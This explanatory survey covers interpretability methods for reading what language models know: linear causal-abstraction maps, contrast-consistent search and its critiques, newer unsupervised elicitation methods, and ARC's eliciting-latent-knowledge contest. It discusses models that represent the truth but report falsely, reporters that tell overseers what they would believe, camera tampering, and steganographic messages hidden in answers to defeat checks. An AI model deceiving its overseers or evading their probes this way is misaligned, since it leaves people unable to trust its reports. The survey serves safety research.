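The most common defence is to allow only linear maps, which is enough to reject the wrong algorithm in the worked example. The network outputs 0 on the base input a = 0, b = 0. Swapping in v from a source where only a is 1, or only b is 1, should raise the output to 1. Swapping in v from a source where both are 1 should leave it at 0. With a linear map the effects add up, so if the first two swaps each raise the output by 1, the third must raise it by 2, and no linear map can pass all three tests.

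The restriction to linear maps assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts along straight directions in their activations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that several standard methods, including distributed alignment search, produce linear features. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of other encodings, such as language models that represent days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. If a network stores an algorithm's variables in one of these forms, researchers who allow only linear maps could miss that it uses the algorithm.

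Linear maps can also make a network seem to implement an algorithm it does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests the rule that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "the woman are". No competent model of English follows this rule. But suppose a model has one direction that separates sentences by the subject's gender, and an unrelated direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two, so that swapping in a woman for a man pushes the verb towards the plural. The rule predicts this effect, although gender does not influence verb number when the model runs normally.

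The team found such a feature in a Pythia model, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also found one in Llama 3.1 8B for an algorithm that seems more plausible, in which the model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. If the model is adding 27 and 64 this way, replacing its carry with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find the carry variable with rotations, but the new map found one that controlled the answers as expected. Removing the two dimensions the map had identified lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent.

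This is strong evidence that the model did not need the feature, but it isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The team also proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two directions exist and the inputs are separated clearly enough, and a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They did not find a formal definition of "unrelated" directions. They relied on their knowledge of English grammar to reject the verb rule, and nobody has comparable knowledge of what reasoning to expect in an unfamiliar model.

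Another 2026 paper, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, studies which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to preserve a causal abstraction. Its theory takes the abstraction as given, so it can show that a correct explanation stays correct under these changes but can't identify one.

### Unseen inputs and simpler maps

Testing on unseen inputs can expose a map that has memorized its training examples. Sutter and colleagues had always tested on new sentences, but with names that also appeared in training. When they used entirely new names, they could no longer align the randomly initialized 410-million-parameter Pythia model, even with complex maps. The trained model still reached perfect accuracy with a non-linear map and fairly high accuracy with a linear one.

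This is the clearest separation between trained and random networks in their experiments, but it appeared only when the held-out inputs contained new names, not just new sentences. Held-out inputs are a good test only if they differ from the training inputs in the ways that matter. For example, if two input variables are always equal in both sets, an explanation can attribute the behavior to the wrong one and never make an error. The features in *Parasite Features* also passed on held-out data, because the misleading directions were present there too.

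The remaining option is to limit the map's complexity. A simple map can't store a large table of answers, so more of the computation has to come from the network. Researchers can use random networks to set the limit, rejecting any map complex enough to align a random network with the algorithm. In the Pythia experiments, this would rule out the eight-layer map but could leave the one-layer map, which aligned perfectly only after the network was trained. This approach assumes that the network's own encoding is simple enough to fit within the limit. If a trained network uses a complicated encoding, a strict limit hides it and a loose one lets in algorithms the network doesn't implement. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose between these errors, and advise researchers to decide case by case.

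Researchers had already argued about the same trade-off for probes, small classifiers trained on a network's activations to detect a concept. A complex probe may learn the concept instead of finding it in the network. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorize, penalizing its complexity, and training it without labels, but never settled the argument. A later theorem showed that arbitrary features can satisfy the training condition of one label-free method.

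## Probes that find a consistent feature other than the model's beliefs

The label-free method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They worried that a language model may write something false even though it represents the truth internally. Training a model to imitate people also trains it to repeat their mistakes, and rewarding it for high ratings may teach it to make errors that the raters can't spot. A more capable model could have the same problem, because the fault lies in the training objective. Burns and colleagues therefore tried to read a model's beliefs from its activations, without relying on its answers or a person's. This is one approach to the wider problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

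### Contrast pairs

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In CCS, that number represents the probability that a text is true. Researchers normally train a probe on labelled examples, but CCS is meant for questions that people can't answer reliably. If people labelled those questions, the probe might learn to predict what people believe instead of what the model believes.

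CCS replaces the labels with contrast pairs. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". They feed both to the model and record its activations at the end of each. Exactly one of the two texts is true, though the researchers don't need to know which.

The texts also differ in their last word, and a probe could easily learn to detect that instead. To prevent this, the researchers subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, then do the same for the "No" texts.

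Burns and colleagues reasoned that beliefs should obey the laws of probability. If a model gives a statement a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation 0.1. Most features of a text don't behave like this. For example, a probe that detects mentions of animals would give a high number to both a statement about cats and its negation. The researchers expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way, so a search for consistency should find the model's beliefs.

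### The results in 2022

The researchers tested six models, including T5 and GPT-J, on ten datasets of questions with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of the test datasets. Across the other five, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, were correct 67.2 per cent of the time. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7 per cent, which the researchers treated as a ceiling.

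CCS was also less sensitive to wording. Its accuracy varied by about 3 percentage points between prompts, compared with 6 for the models' own answers. In another test, putting wrongly answered questions before the real one reduced the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The researchers took this as initial evidence that CCS could work when a model's output is unreliable. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the drop may have come from the extra text itself rather than from the wrong answers.

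Probes trained on one dataset often worked on others, even when the tasks had different labels. Burns and colleagues concluded that models may have a general representation of truth and that CCS may approximately find it.

Many people in AI safety found CCS exciting. A forum commenter later wrote that others had often described it as one of the biggest advances in practical alignment research, and that dozens of people he knew had wanted to work on it. AI agents have also devised a high-scoring method that uses CCS.

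### The loss, worked by hand

Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimize a loss. Writing p(yes) and p(no) for the probe's outputs on the two texts, the loss for one question is:

L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two outputs add up to one. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one output is zero. Training minimizes the average of L over all questions.

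Suppose the dataset has four questions, and somebody has added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of both texts for each question. The table gives the outputs of three probes. One tracks the truth, one tracks the added word, and one always outputs 0.5.

| Question | Added word | Truthful probe: p(yes), p(no) | Word probe: p(yes), p(no) | Constant probe: p(yes), p(no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
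| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | Banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Is Paris in France? | Shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Is the Moon larger than the Earth? | Shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

For the question about 237, the losses are:

- Truthful probe: [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min{0, 1}² = 0 + 0 = 0
- Word probe: [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0 + 0 = 0
- Constant probe: [0.5 − (1 − 0.5)]² + min{0.5, 0.5}² = 0 + 0.25 = 0.25

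The other three questions give the same losses. To get an answer, the researchers average p(yes) with 1 − p(no) and answer "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. The word probe's answers therefore imply that 22 + 59 is 237 and that Paris isn't in France. It gets two of the four questions right, as guessing would on average, but its loss is as low as the truthful probe's.

Burns and colleagues added the confidence term to exclude the constant probe, which is perfectly consistent. They also noted that the confidence term needs the consistency term, since a probe that outputs 0 for every text would have no confidence loss. But neither term penalizes the word probe.

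### Any classification can score zero

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google DeepMind, proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the word probe is one example among a vast number. Their Theorem 1 covers any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for whatever reason. Define a probe by:

p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h

The consistency loss is:

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

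The confidence loss is min{h, 1 − h}². Since h is either 0 or 1, either h or 1 − h is 0, so this loss is also 0. Neither loss can be negative, so the probe is optimal. Its answer to each question is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h, so it reproduces the rule exactly.

Four questions can be sorted into "Yes" and "No" in 16 ways, and in theory each way has a probe with zero loss. For most of their datasets, Burns and colleagues trained on about 600 questions, and 600 questions can be sorted in 2⁶⁰⁰ ways. Real probes can't reach zero loss, because their outputs are strictly between 0 and 1, but they can come close.

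Theorem 2 extends the result to probes with imperfect scores. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is another probe that sorts them that way and has the same loss. This second probe replaces each output p with 1 − p wherever the original probe's answer differs from the desired one. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 mean "Yes", and flipping them gives 0.1 and 0.8, which mean "No". Both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1, so they are equally consistent.

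The proof uses a corrected confidence loss, because the original rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. A probe that must give the same number for every text gets its lowest original loss at 0.4, although nothing about truth favours 0.4 over 0.6. The corrected loss squares the smallest of p(yes), p(no), 1 − p(yes) and 1 − p(no), so it rewards outputs near 0 and near 1 equally.

Farquhar and colleagues stress that both theorems show only that these probes exist, not that training will find them or even that a linear probe can represent them. The probe that training finds depends on the prompt, the model and the optimization method. CCS could still find beliefs in practice, but a low loss isn't evidence that it has, because every other way of sorting the questions meets the condition as well as truth does.

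### How a linear probe can detect "Banana"

In a forum discussion of the paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, a commenter asked how a probe could learn to detect the added word. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so when that word is "Banana", a probe that simply detected "Banana" would output 1 for both. Its consistency loss would then be very high, at [1 − (1 − 1)]² = 1.

Another participant explained that the probe learns a combination of the added word and the answer. Suppose the activations' value along one direction is +1 for "Yes" with "Banana" and for "No" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The "Yes" texts then average 0, as do the "No" texts, so subtracting each group's average changes nothing. The "Yes" text is still +1 and the "No" text −1 on every "Banana" question, and the reverse is true on every "Shed" question. A probe that puts a large weight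 on this direction behaves like the word probe in the table.

This explanation requires the model to record the combination along a separate direction, which the participant said models do. Doing so might be useful to a model because later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of two facts with a weighted sum if the two facts and their combination each have their own direction.

### Experiments with a known distraction

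Farquhar and colleagues then tested which feature training finds. They used T5 with 11 billion parameters, a version of it trained to follow instructions, and Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. Their three datasets came from the 2022 paper and covered film reviews, questions about a passage, and topic classification. They trained probes from 50 random starting points, or seeds, and reported the results for every seed. Burns and colleagues had trained each probe ten times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

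They compared CCS with two other methods that use no labels. Both use the difference between the activations in each pair. One, also from the 2022 paper, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, known as the first principal component. The other, k-means, sorts the differences into two clusters.

The first experiment added "Banana" to half of the film reviews at random and "Shed" to the rest. Without the added words, all three methods classified reviews as positive or negative with high accuracy on Chinchilla. With the added words, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. The principal-component and k-means methods now detected the added word instead. CCS detected it perfectly with many random seeds but not with others.

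The results were less clear for some combinations of model and data. On topic classification with Chinchilla, the principal-component and k-means methods still found the right answer, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The model trained to follow instructions was also more resistant.

Nobody would expect "Banana" and "Shed" in real data, so the second experiment added an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then stated whether she thought the review was positive. Her opinion was chosen at random, regardless of the review. The probes accurately predicted her opinion but not the review's sentiment. This took only one mention of her opinion with Chinchilla and the original T5, but several with the instruction-trained model.

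These probes may have learned Alice's beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler possibility, that the probes detect only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the text. The experiment shows that the probes missed the review's sentiment, but it can't show which of these two features they learned.

In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying the topics of short texts and said that she was an anti-capitalist who always gave the wrong answer when the topic was a company. It never stated her opinion about the text being tested. Half of the test texts were about companies. The CCS probes trained on Chinchilla differed only in their random starting points, but on the company texts almost half of them predicted the answer Alice would give, while the others predicted the correct topic. The probes did well on texts about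 other topics, so the method did not fail in general. The other two methods mostly gave the correct topic on the company texts, and the instruction-trained T5 did well whether or not the prompt mentioned Alice's politics.

In a fourth experiment, the researchers changed only the instructions. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. Telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally and not to fall for myths produced much better probes than a plain prompt did, whether or not the prompt addressed these instructions to a professor character. The other two models showed less systematic differences. If the probes were detecting the model's beliefs, such instructions shouldn't affect them. A researcher without labels would also have no principled way to choose the best prompt.

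### How much the consistency term contributes

The principal-component method ignores the laws of probability, yet it reached 70.1 per cent accuracy in the 2022 tests, against 71.2 for CCS. Scott Emmons had already pointed out that most of CCS's performance seemed to come from the contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also tended to give the same answers. Two methods that are each 80 per cent accurate and make errors independently would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of questions. In every case the team checked, CCS and the principal-component method agreed more often than independent errors would predict. On Chinchilla, the methods without a consistency term did about as well as CCS and varied less between seeds.

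In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) examined the two terms of the CCS loss. They trained CCS probes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 30 seeds. The probes were 99 per cent accurate on statements about which country a city is in, with almost no variation between seeds. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they averaged 71 per cent with a standard deviation of 14 points.

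They then removed one term at a time on the datasets where CCS worked well:

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities and countries | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

CCS was expected to find beliefs because of its consistency term, but most of its accuracy comes from the confidence term. Schouten and Bloem also trained a probe only for consistency, blocking the constant 0.5 solution by other means, and it still did badly. So the confidence term does more than exclude that solution. It pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and truth happens to be such a direction in these datasets.

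A direction with little variation can look consistent just because its readings are small. If both texts in a pair have readings of 0.01, the sum is almost 0 even though the readings aren't opposites. Schouten and Bloem therefore measure how far the two readings cancel relative to how much they vary. This turns the search into a standard matrix calculation with a single exact answer, so it needs no random starting point. On SNLI the method reached 82 per cent accuracy, while individual CCS probes had ranged from 49 to 90 per cent.

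The calculation also ranks every other direction, and it revealed a failure on COPA, an unaltered dataset. The task in COPA is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third, and CCS did little better than chance. When Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme readings on the top-ranked direction, they found that it separated unpleasant events, such as guests going hungry, from pleasant ones, such as guests being gracious. The second-ranked direction predicted the correct answer 70 per cent of the time, slightly better than the best CCS probe. However, they needed the correct answers to know that the second direction was the useful one.

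### What defenders can say

The theorems don't explain why CCS worked as often as it did. With default prompts, probes trained without labels were often accurate, and Burns and colleagues found that many still worked on unrelated tasks, which would be unlikely if they had learned a quirk of one dataset. The worst failures in the 2023 paper came after researchers deliberately added a prominent distraction to the data, which somebody using CCS to catch a lying model wouldn't do.

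Farquhar and colleagues accept that their first experiments were artificial, but answer that real data may contain patterns nobody has noticed, such as questions that all begin with either "What" or "Why". They also report a failed experiment that favours the defence. They wrote statements implying a political stance that goes with certain mistaken beliefs, hoping that CCS would pick up those beliefs, but mostly got inaccurate and inconsistent probes. They thought a bug or a weak model might be the cause, and most of them remained 90 to 95 per cent confident in their original hypothesis.

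Burns's more ambitious defence, according to Farquhar and colleagues, is that only a few features resemble truth, so researchers could find them all and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues disagree because representing what many different people think, including political groups, believers in superstitions and famous individuals, helps a model predict internet text. Each set of opinions would be about as consistent as the model's own. They would be more optimistic if somebody showed that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters it simulates, or found an objective way to tell whether the recovered features include the model's own beliefs. When they polled themselves, they put the chance that CCS would be directly useful for alignment below 5 per cent, and were about 70 per cent confident that the wider family of consistency methods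 wouldn't be either.

Newer methods look for more than consistency under negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. A set scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others. This alone would reward giving every example the same label, so the researchers also penalize contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one mathematics problem as correct. The search runs as follows:

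1. Label a few examples, typically eight, at random.
2. Pick another example and have the model predict its label from those already labelled.
3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the new labels if the score rises. If it falls, keep them only some of the time, and less often as the search goes on.

The researchers then trained the model on the labels it produced. On mathematics and TruthfulQA, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. They also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its scores were similar on average to those of an assistant trained with human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. This is the strongest practical evidence for unsupervised methods so far, because the test was a realistic training run instead of a small classification task.

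Wen and colleagues also built a case that the method couldn't solve, in which an imagined person prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than chance, since the model doesn't associate good poems with the sun. The method finds a concept that the model already associates with the question, so it works only if that concept is the intended one.

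Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, looked for the source of these gains and found that much simpler methods came close to matching them. On Alpaca, a dataset about which of two responses is more helpful and harmless, showing the model a single example with a random label brought it within one percentage point of the accuracy it reached with correctly labelled examples. When they ran the original code on the same dataset, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46. They had confirmed the settings with Wen and colleagues, and other researchers reported similar trouble. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the contradiction check on TruthfulQA may have leaked information about the correct answers. These findings weaken the evidence that the search produces the gains, but they don't affect the result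 that models can often learn from their own labels.

Another approach adds more conditions to CCS. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested whether a probe's outputs remain coherent when a statement is reversed. Using 16 models, they paired harmful statements with safe ones and checked that a probe that accepts one rejects the other. As a control, they replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores fell for models that had separated harmful from safe statements well, which suggests that those scores depended on the negation and not just on an extra word. However, they aimed to measure a probe's coherence, and a simulated character's opinions could pass the same check.

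### Harder tests on Llama 3.1

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on data closer to real use, with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The methods included CCS, the principal-component method, and a substitute for internal coherence maximization that takes less computation and repeatedly feeds the model its own answers as examples. The paper also tested "easy-to-hard" probes, which were trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger in the hope that they would work on harder questions.

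Some tests included a second feature that the methods could find. The mathematics data contained one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and the researchers altered the prompt or one of the solutions at random. In the version about opinions, the person asking is unsure and reports the answer a professor gave. The political statements and news comments came from existing datasets, and the researchers left their distracting features unchanged.

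| Data | Feature requested | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correct solution | Professor's opinion | Most methods lost more than 10 points |
| Mathematics | Correct solution | Extra punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Mathematics | Correct solution | Past or future tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Political statements | Factual accuracy | Left or right leaning | Nearly all followed political leaning |
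| News comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | Nearly all followed toxicity at least as closely |

The last two rows are the best evidence against the objection that critics plant the distracting features. The prompts clearly asked for factual accuracy or sexual explicitness, but most methods returned the more prominent feature. On the same data, every method followed the prompt when it asked for political leaning, so a researcher who tested only that prompt would have thought the method followed instructions.

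CCS also had trouble with uneven data. It works best when about half of the claims it trains on are true, because it subtracts the averages of the "Yes" and "No" texts separately. If every claim were true, every "Yes" text would read +1 on a direction for truth and every "No" text −1. Subtracting the averages would turn all the readings into 0 and erase the feature the probe is meant to find. As expected, CCS did significantly worse on mathematics when it trained only on correct solutions. But it did as well as usual or better when it trained only on incorrect ones, even though the same argument applies.

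The researchers also tested whether the methods could tell harmless sequences of computer commands from ones that downloaded and ran malware. In practice most training examples would be harmless, so they trained on data that was 99 or 100 per cent safe. They measured how often a method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use the unbalanced data, scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. No other method exceeded 0.75 on either model.

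The last test mixed mathematics with claims about what is politically right, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. The researchers measured this by the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences among the mathematics answers. That share would be 100 per cent if a method gave mathematics answers +1 or −1 and every political claim 0, and 50 per cent if it gave both kinds of claim +1 or −1. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60 per cent, even though some ranked the mathematics answers well. In the version of the study published on Anthropic's alignment blog, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that some methods had learned to distinguish mathematics from politics, and that the method that reuses the model's own answers came to mark all politically liberal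 claims as correct. Mixing such different questions is artificial, as they acknowledge, and may have made the difference between them easier to learn.

### Two remedies, and failures that nobody sees

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some would track the truth even if the most prominent feature was something else. Second, they added a little supervision, either by training a probe on both the CCS loss and labelled easy questions, or by giving more weight to the probes that did well on the easy questions. Combining principal-component probes avoided the political distraction but didn't stop probes from following toxicity in the news comments. Each remedy sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on all the tests.

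*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), an earlier proposal, changes the subtraction step. It notes that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the texts, the final "Yes" or "No", and assumes that the next most prominent one is knowledge. The proposed method sorts the pairs into clusters and normalizes each cluster separately, so that a distracting feature shared within a cluster cancels out. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems with a professor's opinion, accuracy barely improved.

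They didn't try training the whole model on its own labels, as Wen and colleagues had done, or study models that deliberately interfere with the probe. A rough classifier might also help balance the training data, though the same prominent features could mislead it.

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers and could see when a probe had found something else. They also used the answers to interpret the unsupervised probes, because CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, and Canavan and colleagues did much the same. Burns and colleagues describe a way to settle this in principle without labels, but their reported scores don't rely on it.

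Unsupervised methods are most useful where there are no known correct answers to check them against. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A probe that had learned a feature other than the model's beliefs would still give confident, consistent answers, and its loss would look normal. They call this a silent failure because people might not notice it until the method failed catastrophically. They recommend testing new methods on data that reproduces the difficulties expected in use, but warn that a method could pass all of their own tests and still fail because of a feature nobody had thought to include.

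## A contest for ways to elicit what a model knows

A year before CCS appeared, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, posed the problem of how to find out what a model knows when people can't check its answers. In early 2022 it offered prizes for ideas and received 197 proposals. Under the rules, a proposal could win without solving the problem.

### The diamond in the vault

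*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main component is a predictor, a network trained to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose forecast video would look best to people. A sequence too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The forecast video would look perfect, so the AI could choose that sequence.

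The predictor could forecast this video correctly only if something in its computation represented the screen. In that sense it "knows" about the tampering, even though the video does not show it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training such a system to report what it knows.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in plain language. People train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, then hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones. But two very different reporters would fit the training data:

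- **Direct translator:** it works out from the predictor's internal state what happened, and puts that into human terms.
- **Human simulator:** it works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

Suppose somebody asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

| What happens | Person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
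| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | No |
| The thief takes it behind a screen showing the diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The training data contain only situations where people can see what happened, so both reporters score perfectly. If the data included a case with the screen, people would label it "Yes", and training would favour the human simulator.

Better data help less than one might expect. The vault's operator could label their own tricks, which other observers would miss, and AI assistants could teach people more about the vault. But a reporter could then simulate these better-informed people, and it would still give wrong answers when the predictor relied on something they did not understand.

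The formal part of the problem statement requires a training method that uses about as much computation as training the original system and leaves its performance about the same. The important part, which is less formal, is that the model must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge, such as a feature inside the model that improves its performance by tracking a fact, but do not define it. They did not expect to have a definition until somebody solved the problem, and they left the final decision to human judgement. They thought this was acceptable because every proposal so far had failed in a way that nobody would dispute.

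### Builder and breaker

ARC studies the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker, roles that one person can play in turn:

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor and the people in it reason.
3. The builder says which reporter the method ought to find there.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the method could find instead.
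5. The builder can argue that the breaker's world is implausible or inconsistent.

The builder needs a new method after losing a round, and the breaker needs a new counterexample. The breaker's world only has to be possible, not likely. In the usual counterexample, the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the influences between them, used for calculating probabilities.

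Because the training answers can't distinguish the two reporters, many proposals penalize some feature of how the human simulator works. One of ARC's own proposals penalizes reporters that are consistent with many predictors. A direct translator is specific to one predictor because it depends on details such as which internal variables represent the diamond, and it produces gibberish if those change. A human simulator needs only the forecast video, so it works with any predictor that represents video the same way.

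Suppose a reporter's total penalty is its complexity plus the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with, and training selects the lowest total. The numbers here are only illustrative:

| Reporter | Complexity | Logarithm of number of predictors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Direct translator | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Human simulator with a check | 1,100 | 0 | 1,100 |

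The penalty makes the direct translator better than the ordinary human simulator. The breaker responds with a human simulator that contains a description of the intended predictor. It behaves normally when attached to that predictor and gives nonsense when attached to any other. This reporter beats the direct translator if the description adds 100 to the complexity, but loses if it adds 300. The breaker therefore needs a predictor that is enormous but easy to describe, and suggests a simulation of physics, in which a few laws govern a vast number of atoms.

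### What a prize required

The Alignment Research Center offered between $5,000 and $50,000 per prize. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, required a training method to handle every counterexample described so far, so that the breaker would need to specify something new to defeat it. The announcement also listed the features of a difficult world, for example that direct translation could be arbitrarily complex while simulating a person stayed easy, and that tampering could leave no trace that any later action would reveal. Entrants had to cope with all of these features together or show that some were impossible.

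The condition became stricter during the contest because later entries also had to handle any new counterexample ARC posted in the comments. ARC reserved the $50,000 prize for a proposal that it had not considered and that either seemed sufficiently promising or required a new idea to break.

ARC stated that a proposal could win without solving the ELK problem. A winning method therefore met the prize condition but missed the purpose of the problem, and anyone who had read the rules would have known this could happen. The contest was also meant to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and a proposal that failed in an instructive way could do that.

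The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers entries submitted before 14 January 2022. ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to 8 of them, including $20,000 to Sam Marks. It would also have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he sat on its board. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists the final totals as 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000.

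About 90 per cent of the 197 proposals fell into a few families of ideas, so the contest produced far fewer than 197 independent attempts on the problem. The proposals converged more than ARC had expected, and ARC had already considered most of the approaches, although several proposals contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it.

Judging was sometimes difficult. Several entries penalized reporters for reading too many of the predictor's activations, and the counterexample to them had the same structure as one in the original report but wasn't identical. ARC found it ambiguous whether this counterexample counted as new. It acknowledged that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

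### Rewarding informative answers

When two worlds produce the same video, a human simulator gives the same answers in both, while a direct translator can answer differently. Some entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A bad reporter can get this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers are then unrelated to what happened. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only honorable mentions.

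The largest group of winning entries proposed making the answers useful to another AI, for example one that tries to guess the predictor's activations from them. Random answers might contain the necessary information, but an AI with limited computation would struggle to recover it. The group included an entry by Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma, who later co-wrote the 2023 critique of CCS.

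A bad reporter can still score well through steganography, hiding messages to the other AI in its phrasing and word order while telling people whatever they would believe. Entrants blocked this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that a reporter could hide the message in its answers about facts that the video doesn't settle. For example, when asked whether anybody has tampered with the camera, it might give whichever answer carried the message best.

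ARC treated these two counterexamples differently. It thought that a reporter could essentially always hide information in its phrasing, so a proposal that failed for this reason earned at most an honorable mention. Hiding information in a consistent set of facts might be computationally infeasible, so ARC gave prizes to proposals that it could defeat only by making the additional pessimistic assumption that a reporter could do this.

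### Requiring smooth answers

Marks's proposal relied on continuity. Suppose a thief tries repeatedly to steal the diamond, putting up the screen in 1 second on the first attempt and halving the time on each later one. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames, and the video shows nothing unusual. The human simulator answers that the diamond was stolen on the first nine attempts but is safe on the tenth. The direct translator's answers hardly change. Training could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

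The counterexample is a predictor that stores its description of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters the stored text but reverses its meaning, so truthful answers would change abruptly, and the human simulator's answers could easily change more smoothly. ARC had not found a definition of continuity that avoided this problem.

### The obfuscated human simulator

A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, and some entrants proposed looking for that model. For instance, one could test how easily another network can use the reporter's internal workings to predict human behaviour, such as how uncertain people would feel about an answer. Training would then penalize reporters that made this prediction easier.

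ARC's counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator, whose code is scrambled so that it gives the same answers but nobody can reuse its parts. Many cryptographers think a very strong form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, in which the program reveals essentially nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Weaker scrambling would be enough to defeat the actual entries. If simulating a person is much simpler than direct translation, the scrambled simulator could still be simpler than the direct translator, and training would still select it.

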